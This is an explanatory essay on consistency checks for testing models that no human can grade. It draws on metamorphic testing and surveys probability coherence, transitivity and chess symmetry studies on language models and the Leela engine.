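# Logical relations and domain invariances as consistency checks for superhuman models

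## What a consistency check is and where its rule comes from

A consistency check is a way to test a model when nobody available can mark its answers. The tester asks the model several linked questions and looks for answers that cannot all be right. Suppose a forecasting model gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass this year and, in a separate conversation, a 60% chance that it will not. The two figures should add up to 100%, so the tester can tell there is a mistake before the vote happens. The same approach works for a chess engine. If a position has no pawns and no castling rights, rotating the board by 90 degrees does not change the result under best play. If the engine scores the rotated position as much worse for White, at least one of its two scores is wrong, and even a beginner can see this without knowing who is ahead.

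The judge is the person or weaker system that looks for contradictions. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed the method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* for models that outperform every human who might assess them. They tested it on chess engines and on language models making forecasts and legal decisions, and found contradictions in all three tasks. Only the chess engines were superhuman. The forecasting and legal tasks stood in for future superhuman cases because nobody can mark their answers either, since the forecast events have not happened yet and lawyers disagree about the legal decisions.

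### The general form

Call the questions x₁, …, xₙ and their right answers y₁, …, yₙ. The right answers exist, but the judge does not know them. Fluri and colleagues write a rule as an implication:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(y₁, …, yₙ)

P is a relation among the questions, and Q is a relation among the right answers. For the bill, P is "x₂ is the negation of x₁" and Q is "y₁ + y₂ = 1". For the chess position, P is "x₂ is x₁ with the board turned, and there are no pawns or castling rights", and Q is "y₁ = y₂". The judge confirms P by reading the questions, then tests whether the model's answers satisfy Q. If they do not, there is a violation. Since the right answers would satisfy Q, a violation shows that at least one of the model's answers is wrong, but not which one.

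Forecasts need more care because the "right" probability is not obvious. The bill either passes or does not, so in hindsight the answer is 1 or 0, and a forecast of 70% matches neither. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) therefore require a rule to hold both for every possible outcome of the events and for the forecasts of an ideal forecaster, whose probabilities exactly reflect the real uncertainty. The negation rule meets both requirements.

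Language models also give slightly different numbers from one run to the next, so in practice a check requires its equation to hold only approximately. Paleka and colleagues count a violation only if it is at least as large as the error of giving 50% to an event and 60% to its negation.

### Soundness and completeness

A check is sound if every violation it reports is a real error, and complete if it catches every error. Fluri and colleagues mostly chose rules that always hold, accepting that they would find fewer bugs. Software testers have the same priority. *GenMorph* (2023), a paper on generating such rules automatically, puts zero false positives first and the fewest false negatives second. In that paper, a false positive is a pair of inputs that the program handles correctly but that still breaks the rule.

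Putting soundness first makes particular sense for strong models. Suppose a rule is slightly off and raises a false alarm on one set of linked questions in 200. If a weak model really contradicts itself on one set in five, only about one report in forty is spurious, which matters little. If a strong model contradicts itself on one set in a thousand, five reports out of six are spurious, and the judge cannot weed them out by looking up the right answers. Fluri and colleagues conclude, however, that as bugs become rarer, testers may have to relax soundness to find any at all, and let humans or trusted models vet the results. Both points seem right, although they conflict.

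A forecaster can pass a consistency check without being accurate. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the checks on negation and paraphrase.

### Origins in software testing

The method comes from software testing and predates the models. Elaine Weyuker pointed out in 1982 that testers usually assume they have an "oracle", some way to tell whether an output is correct, but that for many programs they have none. To address this problem, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed taking a test that the program had apparently passed and deriving new tests from it, whose outputs must stand in a known relation to the first test's output. Metamorphic testing checks such relations when the correct output is unknown.

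One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. For a large network, nobody can easily confirm that the path is the shortest. But the tester can swap the start and end and check that the distance stays the same, or pick a point along the path and check that the shortest distances from it to each end add up to the total. Another example is a program that solves systems of linear equations. Their faulty version returns a correct solution to a system of three equations, so substituting the solution back into the equations would not reveal the fault. But if the tester swaps the second and third equations, which doesn't change the problem, the program reports that no solution exists.

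*MR-Scout* (2023), a later paper in the field, extracts these rules from existing test cases and treats each one as an implication from a relation among inputs to a relation among outputs, which is the same form as P implies Q. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their work draws on this field, but they target tasks where the truth is beyond human knowledge, whereas in most earlier work on machine learning it was only expensive to obtain.

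Chen and colleagues also noted that their method generally requires knowledge of the problem domain. For example, swapping start and end works on a network of two-way roads but fails if some roads are one-way. A tester who did not know which kind of network the program handled would report bugs that were not there.

### Two sources of rules

Rules based on logical relations need far less of that knowledge, because these relations follow from the meaning of "not", "and" and "if", or from the axioms of probability, whatever the subject. The simplest is the negation rule. Another is that the probability of A, times the probability of B given A, equals the probability that both happen. A set of probabilities that agrees with the axioms is called coherent, and a judge can test for coherence with the same few formulas whether the questions are about elections or epidemics.

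A domain invariance is a rule, specific to one field, that the right answer stays the same or moves in only one direction (monotonicity) when the input changes in a given way. These rules are true for quite different reasons, so they can fail a judge in different ways.

In chess, the invariance follows from rules that people made, so no experiment could refute it. Pawns move in only one direction, and castling requires the king and a rook to be on their original squares. Without pawns or castling, the rules don't distinguish one side of the board from another. A position then has up to eight equivalent versions under rotation and reflection, which together form its orbit. The two examples from Chen and colleagues are of the same type, but they rest on mathematical definitions instead of game rules.

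Physics offers conservation laws and symmetries as rules for consistency checks, but whether they hold is an empirical question, and physicists have sometimes been wrong about it. They long assumed that the laws of nature do not distinguish left from right, until Chien-Shiung Wu's 1956 experiment on radioactive decay showed that the weak interaction does. A check built on mirror symmetry would have reported an error in a model that predicted her result correctly. A more common mistake is to apply a valid law outside its range. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, tested neural networks that stand in for slow physical simulations. When they moved from flow past a cylinder to compressible flow around an airfoil, they had to reject the continuity rule for incompressible fluids, because violating it there would not have been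 evidence of an error in the network.

In law, a rule holds because people follow it. Fluri and colleagues altered the criminal records of real suspects and looked for cases in which a language model denied bail on the original record but approved it on a worse one. Lawyers call the principle behind this test *a fortiori* reasoning. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) formalises it as a two-way monotonicity. Once a court has decided a case for one side, any case with all the same factors for that side, and no new ones for the other, must go the same way. The second condition matters because one added fact can reverse the outcome. *Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2020) gives the example of a defendant guilty of homicide and a later one who killed in self-defence. Applying the rule therefore requires someone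 to know which side each fact favours.

A deeper difficulty with norms is that the "right answer" can mean either what a court does or what it ought to do. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, write norms as one-way rules, such as a larger fine for a car that stays illegally parked for longer, all else equal. They point out that reasonable ethical stances conflict, and that imposing a norm on a model can lower its measured accuracy where the data are biased. So a model that accurately predicts what biased courts do may break the rule, and this is an error only if the right answer is what the courts ought to do.

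### Mixed cases

The division is not clean, and several of the most widely used rules fall across it.

Logic requires that two wordings of one question get the same answer, and Paleka and colleagues list paraphrase among their logical checks. But judging whether two wordings mean the same thing takes knowledge of the language and the field. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 write the paraphrases, filtered them by hand, and conceded that some bad ones might have slipped through. One of their published examples treats a question about 100 *deaths* in a conflict between the United States and China as equivalent to one about 100 *casualties*. In military usage casualties include the wounded, so a good forecaster could properly give the casualties question a higher probability.

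Many logical checks rely on a fact about the domain in this way. Fluri and colleagues observe that a model which gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. This follows because a team has to survive the group stage to win the tournament, and under probability theory an outcome can't be more likely than something it requires.

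The rule that a world record cannot get worse with time holds if the record is the fastest valid run so far, because new runs can only lower that time or leave it unchanged. The rule can occasionally fail for the official list, because a federation can annul a record. In 1989 the athletics federation annulled Ben Johnson's 1987 time of 9.83 seconds for the 100 metres after he admitted using steroids, and the record went back up to Carl Lewis's 9.92. Apart from such annulments, the rule is true by stipulation, like the rules of chess.

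Fluri and colleagues also checked whether a chess engine's evaluation stays the same after its recommended move. Under optimal play, a position is worth exactly what it is worth after the best move. This is a general rule about decisions that holds in any such game, and only the particular moves are specific to chess. The judge does not know the best move and has to use the one the engine recommends. A violation therefore means that the evaluation before the move, the evaluation after it or the recommendation itself is wrong. All three are the engine's outputs, so the check still proves an error. The check is slightly inexact because uncertainty about the result shrinks as the game goes on, and even a good evaluation may drift slightly. Fluri and colleagues do not count differences that small as failures.

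The same difficulty arises in *MetaSpace* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which tests the spatial judgement of AI agents that control robots and drones, and divides its rules into logical and physical ones. It classes the triangle inequality as physical, although it is a theorem of Euclidean geometry. Its logical rules include the rule that if A is east of B and B is east of C, then A is east of C. This holds inside a kitchen but fails on a globe, where Tokyo is east of London, Los Angeles is east of Tokyo across the Pacific, and London is east of Los Angeles.

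### Where a judge might start

There are two views on which checks a judge with limited time should run first. One favors logical relations, because they apply across subjects and require the least knowledge from the judge. Paleka and colleagues found that consistency on some of them correlates with forecasting accuracy. The other favors domain invariances, because a model can be perfectly coherent and still be wrong about its field. Checks based on the rules of chess exposed rare but severe blunders in superhuman engines.

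A more sceptical view is to rely on neither until someone has tried the check where the answers are known. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), which applies to language models the tests that economists developed for surveys of people's stated preferences, warns that "Consistency is not accuracy." In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave two language models finance questions with known answers, varied each question in up to ten ways, and found that 60% of the wrong answers were highly consistent across the variants. Their counts also show that consistency was informative, since about 6% of the highly consistent answers were wrong, against about 34% of the others. Calculating these figures required known answers, and Zhang and colleagues advise checking a small labelled sample before trusting consistency in a new field.

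## The case for logical relations

A judge who knows nothing about monetary policy can still catch some errors in a model's forecasts of interest rates. Suppose the model gives a 40% chance that the central bank will cut rates by June and a 30% chance that it will cut them by December. Every cut by June is also a cut by December, so at least one figure is wrong. The same check would work in a subject where models outperformed every human expert.

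*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) bases the most general version of this argument on a theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1937. The theorem concerns a forecaster who must accept bets at odds that match her stated probabilities. A Dutch book is a set of bets against her that makes a profit however events turn out. De Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists if and only if her probabilities are incoherent, meaning that they violate the axioms of probability. This matters to a judge because if no Dutch book exists, the probabilities satisfy the axioms completely, and no further logical test of the same answers can find a fault.

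A judge who searches a fixed set of forecasts for a Dutch book and finds none has tested everything that probability theory implies about them. Software testers rarely have such a guarantee, because a rule they have not tried might still expose a bug. The search for a Dutch book is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly, although the number of possible outcomes can multiply as the judge adds questions.

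The search does not require knowing the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 checks from 900 questions about events up to 2028, and *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) scored forecasts of stock returns two, five and ten years ahead. Andrews proposes using these tests alongside other kinds of evaluation, since coherent beliefs can still be terrible.

### Ten checks on probabilities

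Paleka and colleagues use ten checks. In the table, F(P) is the probability the forecaster gives event P, and "Q given P" is a question that counts only if P happens.

| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q), where P and Q are two wordings of one question |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q), where P implies Q |
| And-or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) |
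| And | max(F(P) + F(Q) − 1, 0) ≤ F(P and Q) ≤ min(F(P), F(Q)) |
| Or | max(F(P), F(Q)) ≤ F(P or Q) ≤ min(1, F(P) + F(Q)) |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q and not P) |
| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) |
| Chained conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) |
| Expected evidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) |

The interest-rate example is a consequence check. For the conditional check, suppose a candidate has a 50% chance of winning her party's nomination and a 40% chance of winning the presidency if she is nominated. Then the chance that she wins both must be 20%. The last row is about evidence that has not yet arrived. For example, the chance of a recession must equal the average of its chance if oil prices double and its chance if they don't, weighted by how likely each case is.

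Three of the checks (consequence, and, or) are inequalities, so a range of answers can pass. For example, a forecaster that gives P 70% and Q 60% can put the chance of both anywhere from 30% to 60%. The other seven are equations, which the answers must satisfy to within an allowance for noise. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o write the linked questions, then asked the forecaster each one separately so that it could not adjust one answer to fit another.

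### One unit for every violation

Fluri and colleagues scored each kind of violation with its own formula, which made it hard to tell whether a model was worse at negation or at conditional probability. Paleka and colleagues later replaced these formulas with an arbitrage metric, which measures the profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting the inconsistency.

They treat each forecast as a price in a prediction market. The forecaster acts as a market maker, a trader who always quotes a price and shifts it as others buy and sell. The price has to shift because, if it were fixed, a bettor could repeat a winning set of bets forever and earn as much from a tiny inconsistency as from a huge one. Under the logarithmic rule they chose, a bettor who moves the price of an event from a to b receives log(b/a) dollars if the event happens and log((1 − b)/(1 − a)) dollars if it does not, where a negative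 amount is a loss.

The bettor chooses a new price for every question in the check. For each choice, the metric adds up the profit in every outcome that logic allows and keeps the worst one. The size of the violation, V, is the best worst case that the bettor can achieve:

V = max over new prices of [ min over possible outcomes of (total profit) ]

Take a forecaster that gives a bill a 50% chance of passing and a 60% chance of not passing. The second answer implies a 40% chance of passing, so the forecaster has in effect quoted two prices, 0.5 and 0.4, for the same event. The bettor picks a single probability p between them, moving the first price from 0.5 to p and the second from 0.6 to 1 − p. The best p gives the same profit whether or not the bill passes:

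p = √(0.5 × 0.4) / [√(0.5 × 0.4) + √(0.5 × 0.6)] ≈ 0.4495

- If the bill passes, the bettor loses 0.1065 on the first question and gains 0.1166 on the second, a profit of 0.0101.
- If it does not pass, the bettor gains 0.0962 on the first and loses 0.0861 on the second, again a profit of 0.0101.

The guaranteed profit is therefore about one cent. For any negation pair, the calculation reduces to a single formula:

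V = −2 log[ √(F(P) × (1 − F(not P))) + √((1 − F(P)) × F(not P)) ]

Paleka and colleagues use this pair of forecasts as their threshold, which corresponds to V = 0.01 in dollars. If the forecasts are 50% and 51%, the gap is a tenth as large but the profit is only about a hundredth, so slight variation between runs has little effect on V. Errors near certainty increase V more. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but the formula gives V ≈ 0.057, more than five times as much. The difference is larger in terms of odds, since a 1% chance of failure means odds of 99 to 1 that the bill passes, while an 89% chance of passing means odds of only about 8 to 1.

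The common unit lets a judge add up violations across checks and subjects. It is not comparable between studies, because there is more than one reasonable way to limit the bets. For example, Andrews and Sarkar keep prices fixed and cap the total stake, and under their rule the 50% and 60% pair earns five cents per dollar staked.

### From GPT-4 to the link with accuracy

The first forecasting experiment is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 questions in 1,220 variants. These were 175 questions with their negations, 104 questions in several wordings, 50 questions about quantities that can move in only one direction (such as the number of people who have climbed Everest), and 51 sets of questions linked by Bayes' rule. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted scores above 0.2 as strong violations.

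GPT-4 strongly violated negation on 10.9% of the pairs, down from 52.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The rate of strong violations also fell from 30.8% to 12.5% for paraphrase and from 42.0% to 16.0% for monotonicity, but only from 68.6% to 58.8% for Bayes' rule. When Fluri and colleagues asked the same question repeatedly, they found that randomness explained less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations. They concluded that complicated checks might still find errors after models had improved a great deal.

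The percentages fairly show the improvement from one model to the next, but the gap between 10.9% and 58.8% is partly due to the scoring. Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the discrepancy in Bayes' rule, so a discrepancy of 0.04 counted as strong, compared with 0.2 for negation. They had some reason to be stricter, because both sides of Bayes' rule give the probability that two events both happen. That probability is often small, so a small discrepancy can be a large proportional error.

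Paleka and colleagues then asked whether consistent forecasters are also more accurate. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, on questions whose outcomes became known only after the models' training data ended. One set of questions came from prediction markets and the other from news articles. They correlated each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome (lower is better). A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The table gives these correlations under the arbitrage metric and shows how often one reasoning model, o1-mini, exceeded the threshold.

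| Check | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions | o1-mini violations, market | o1-mini violations, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% | 18% |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% | 57% |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% | 23% |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% | 48% |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60% | 63% |
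| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% | 66% |
| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% | 54% |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% | 45% |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 | | |

The two conditional checks have the highest correlations on both question sets. The negation check looks useful on market questions, but on news questions the forecasters that violated it more were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

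A possible reason is that some checks are easy to pass by hedging. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks, including negation and paraphrase. It fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5, and it also fails the chained conditional and "but" checks. Those three checks have the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions. The pattern is weaker on the market questions, where the "but" check has a correlation of only 0.20.

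Paleka and colleagues also caution that they tested few forecasters, and that a better model is likely to be both more consistent and more accurate, without one causing the other. To see how much general ability might explain, they correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and got 0.55 on market questions and 0.38 on news questions. The correlations for the ten checks together were only slightly higher, at 0.62 and 0.49. The conditional check had a much stronger correlation, but it was singled out from the ten only after the results were in. The correlations also depend on the choice of metric. On market questions, the correlation for expected evidence rises from 0.20 to 0.77 under their alternative metric, which measures violations in standard deviations.

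Andrews and Sarkar's study of fifteen newer models supports the link between coherence and accuracy. They gave each model the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events about the next day's return. One model gave 40% to a small fall and 38.33% to a small rise, but gave "a small fall or a small rise" 81.67% instead of their sum, 78.33%. The average guaranteed profit from betting against such inconsistencies ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' ranking by coherence closely matched their ranking by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

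Coherence also distinguished the models with less data. The confidence intervals separated 101 of the 105 pairs of models on coherence but only 32 on accuracy. This helps a judge who has few questions or cannot wait for outcomes. But coherence varied a hundredfold across the models while their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so a large difference in coherence may correspond to a small one in accuracy. The returns may also have been in some models' training data, which would improve both measures, although Brier scores near 0.2 are too high for much accurate recall.

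### Are the simple checks wearing out?

If strong models stop contradicting themselves on negation, the easiest check in the table will reveal few errors. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested for such contradictions in Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that answers yes/no and multiple-choice questions with probabilities instead of text. They compared it with Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model.

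Li and colleagues used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which is correct. In 100 of them, the model had to say whether a first sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, it had to say what conclusion a medical text supports. They asked ten questions per item. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply and whether one of the other two applied. The tenth question was which label applied.

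Jev gives slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, which alone would produce some inconsistency. Li and colleagues therefore asked it every question twice and calculated how large a violation a perfectly coherent system with the same random variation would show. This noise floor was 0.013. Jev's probabilities for a label and its negation should sum to 1, but the sum was off by 0.064 on average, about five times the noise floor.

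Jev did worse on the three labels together. Their probabilities should have added up to 1, but the total averaged 1.14. Li and colleagues traced both results to the same fault. Jev gave single labels an average probability of 0.380 instead of one third, which is 0.047 too high. The three-label sum includes this excess three times, while a negation pair includes it only once. The larger check therefore made the existing error easier to see here, but it did not uncover a new kind.

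Qwen's results depended on how Li and colleagues obtained its probabilities. When they used the model's scores for the next word, the average negation gap was 0.293, and in 196 of 480 pairs the model answered "no" to both a statement and its negation. When they asked the model to write down a probability, the gap fell to 0.122 and it leaned towards "yes" instead. A violation therefore shows a fault in the model under a particular method of questioning, and another method may change or remove it. They also ran Qwen with its reasoning mode off, so the result may not apply to models that think before answering.

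Li and colleagues mention that GPT-5 satisfies negation almost perfectly. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) reported this finding after repeating an experiment about the 2020 US election. GPT-5 was asked to play each of 553 human participants, given their age, gender, education and home state, and to estimate 78 probabilities in each role, such as the chance that Biden would win Ohio. The sum of its probabilities for Biden and Trump winning the same state differed from 100% by an average of 0.004 percentage points, compared with about 25 points for the human participants.

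The set-up made it much easier for GPT-5 to pass the negation check. Imannezhad and colleagues let the model see its seven most recent answers, to imitate human short-term memory, and they asked the six questions about single states first. When GPT-5 gave Trump's chance in Ohio after Biden's, it could look up its earlier figure and subtract it from 100%. Paleka and colleagues asked every question separately, as did Andrews and Sarkar in their main experiment. The GPT-5 result does not establish that the model would pass negation under those conditions.

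GPT-5 did less well on "and" and "or". In 18.8% of its judgments about two results both happening, it gave the combination a higher probability than one of its parts, and 18.7% of its "or" judgments broke the corresponding rule. For most of these questions, GPT-5 could no longer see its single-state answers. Imannezhad and colleagues counted violations of any size, so these rates look worse next to an average gap than they would if both used the same measure. But GPT-5 did very well on one compound test, in which its probabilities for the four possible results in a pair of states added up to 1 with an average error of 0.001.

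Andrews and Sarkar provide cleaner evidence that compound questions are harder. They compared sets of eight events, which kept the number of questions the same, and found more incoherence in sets whose events were more tightly linked. They also found that GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when asked about all 14 events in a single prompt. For Jev, asking all ten questions in one request made no difference.

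Together, the studies suggest that negation checks are becoming less useful for models that can see both questions at once. It is too early to say whether this also holds for separate sessions, since the only strong result for a recent frontier model comes from a test with memory. Compound checks find more errors, but not in every case. On market questions, o1-mini failed the chained conditional check about half as often as the negation check. A judge who wants to keep finding errors would do better to ask the questions separately and search the whole set of answers for a Dutch book than to rely on any one formula.

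A falling violation rate can also be misleading, because a forecaster that gives 100% to a single precise outcome is perfectly coherent even if the forecast is foolish. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), part of the apparent gain in coherence in larger models came from this kind of unwarranted certainty. Li and colleagues guarded against it by comparing Jev and Qwen on pairs where both gave similar probabilities to the first statement, and Jev's advantage remained.

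### Transitivity and the money pump

Logical relations can test choices as well as probabilities. If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A should be at least as good as C. If a chooser can compare any two options on a finite list and its choices follow this rule, an observer can assign each option a score so that the scores explain all the choices. No such scores exist if the chooser prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

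The classic argument against circular preferences is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar to exchange anything for something it prefers. It starts with C and pays a dollar to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It wanted each trade, yet it ends up with C again and three dollars less. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, note that if the agent is a language model acting for a client, the client loses the money.

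The money pump argument assumes that the agent considers each trade on its own. An agent that foresaw the whole sequence could refuse the first swap and keep its money. Even when the pump works, it shows that the preferences together lose the agent money, not necessarily that one of them is wrong. A negation violation always proves an error, but a preference cycle proves one only if a correct ranking exists.

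Factual questions have a single correct ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open models on four kinds of comparison: which of two US cities has more people, which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair in both orders and in four wordings. In nearly every case, the choices were too irregular to come from a single ranking with random errors. The irregularity remained among answers to one wording in one order.

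Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may mix several rankings, each consistent in itself, because it learned from many people who disagree. This is a reasonable account of the moral dilemmas and the jokes, but it does less to justify inconsistency about city populations, where at most one ranking can be right. The statistical model that best fitted OLMo 3 7B's choices used the equivalent of nearly five different rankings of the same cities, while one ranking was enough for two Gemma models.

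Other recent results vary with the task. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments described by an expected return and a level of risk, and found transitivity at or near 100%. But moving an option within the list could change how strongly the models favoured it, and so could adding a third option that was plainly worse than one of the others.

Moral choices gave much weaker results. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongful acts was worse. The acts violated different values, such as loyalty, fairness or not causing physical harm. Each model faced 12 sets of choices, for a total of 60. In 36 sets, a single ranking matched the model's more likely choice for every pair. Only 8 sets passed when the model had to make each of those choices with at least 90% probability. GPT-5.2 did best, passing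 the lenient test on 10 of its 12 sets and the strict one on 6.

Changing which act came first altered the ranking, or the way it failed, in 26 of 30 comparisons. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers across all its sets, these changes disappeared, and four of the five models appeared to have a stable moral ranking, nearly the same for all four. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched no ranking the model had given in any single set. A judge who averages answers before testing for transitivity may therefore find a stable ranking that the model does not have. The models had no chance to deliberate, because Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off and took their probabilities from the first word of each answer.

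Developers also use language models to compare the answers of other models, and these judgments are sometimes circular too, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found inconsistent triples in about 4% of cases when GPT-4-Turbo compared models of clearly different quality, and in about 8% when the three models were closely matched. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the rate was between 21% and 23% throughout. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, the rates were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Xu and colleagues also found that the order of a leaderboard could change depending on which model the others were compared with.

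### When circles are correct

Some relations that sound like rankings are not transitive. For example, three dice can carry the numbers 2, 4 and 9 on the first, 1, 6 and 8 on the second, and 3, 5 and 7 on the third, with each number appearing twice. The first die rolls higher than the second five times in nine, and the second beats the third and the third beats the first at the same rate. A transitivity check would mark a model as inconsistent for correctly reporting these results.

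In competitive games, too, one strategy can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first, as in rock, paper, scissors. Xu and colleagues cite research on real games in which such cycles are most common among players of middling strength and rarer among the weakest and the strongest. Because of such cycles, developers of AI systems for complex games such as StarCraft tested their systems against many opponents instead of one.

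A group can also have circular preferences even when none of its members do. Suppose one voter ranks three options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. Chawla and colleagues trace the observation to Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century. The Marquis de Condorcet later formalised it, and it is now known as Condorcet's paradox.

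The paradox matters for language models because companies train them on the combined preferences of many people. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) presents it as a limit on reward models, which score each answer so that training can favour those with higher scores. Just three people with different rankings can produce a group preference that no such scores can represent. A model that correctly predicts which of two answers most people would choose must therefore sometimes make intransitive predictions.

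A system that gives each answer one fixed score and always prefers the higher score cannot have circular preferences, so its perfect transitivity is no evidence of good judgment. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes an alternative that represents each answer by a list of numbers and can express circular preferences where they exist.

Checking transitivity requires more knowledge of the subject than checking negation. Transitivity holds for populations, half-lives, prices and probabilities, because each is measured on a single scale. For "usually beats" or "most people prefer", a judge first has to find out whether such a scale exists.

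## The case for domain invariances: evidence from chess

Probability theory offers a judge almost no way to test a chess engine. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine far stronger than any human player, estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss in each position. These must add up to 100%, but the formula for Leela's winning chance assumes that they do, so they would add up even if Leela misjudged every position.

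The rules of chess provide harder tests, such as board rotation, which even a beginner can verify. A short program can rotate 200,000 boards and compare the engine's scores, which should match however strong the engine is.

### Four checks and their conditions

Fluri and colleagues applied four checks to Leela. The engine scores a position from −1 (a certain loss) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a certain win) for the player whose turn it is.

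| Check | Where it applies | What the scores must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Forced move | The player has exactly one legal move | Score after the move = minus the score before it |
| Board transformation | No pawns and no castling rights | Same score for all eight rotations and reflections |
| Colour swap | Any position | Same score for the player to move |
| Recommended move | Any position | Score after the engine's chosen move ≈ minus the score before it |

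The minus signs appear because the turn passes to the opponent, whose gain is the first player's loss.

A forced move cannot change who is winning, since the player had no choice. The recommended-move check extends this idea to every position by using the move the engine itself would choose. A rule that compared each position with all the positions one move away would be much stricter, and would determine every evaluation in chess.

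Fluri and colleagues call the colour swap position mirroring. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which uses chess symmetries to test language models, lists the steps in this swap. The judge flips the board from top to bottom, changes the colour of every piece and gives the turn to the other player. The judge must also swap the two sides' castling rights and move any square where a pawn could capture *en passant* (a special capture available for one turn only) along with the board. If the judge forgets a step, the second position may not be equivalent to the first. Leela's score should stay the same after the swap, but many programs always score from White's side, so their scores should change sign. A tester who confused the two conventions would report errors in a perfect engine.

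Rotations and reflections have stricter conditions. A quarter turn would make pawns move sideways, and a half turn would make them move backwards. A left-right reflection keeps pawns moving in the right direction, so it is valid with pawns on the board, but only if neither player can still castle. In castling, the king moves two squares towards a rook and the rook jumps over it. The king must start on the e-file, just to the right of the centre from White's side. A reflection puts it on the d-file, where it cannot castle, so a player may lose a useful move.

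Draw by repetition is another complication because it depends on earlier positions in the game. The judge has to present both boards without a history or transform the whole history along with the board.

### What the checks found in Leela

For three of the checks, Fluri and colleagues used 400,000 middle-game positions from games between masters. The board transformations needed positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so they generated 200,000 random pawnless positions with the same four pieces on each side. Leela examined 400 continuations, or nodes, before giving each score, and it plays at a superhuman level even with this small search. They also removed nearly all randomness from the engine so that repeated runs would give almost the same scores.

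The table shows how often the two scores differed by more than a given amount. A difference of 0.25 corresponds to an eighth of a point when a win earns one point and a draw earns half a point.

| Check | Positions | Above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
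| Colour swap | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Leela was usually consistent, but the samples were large enough to reveal many exceptions. About 1,200 pawnless positions had a difference above 0.25, compared with about 40 colour-swapped positions.

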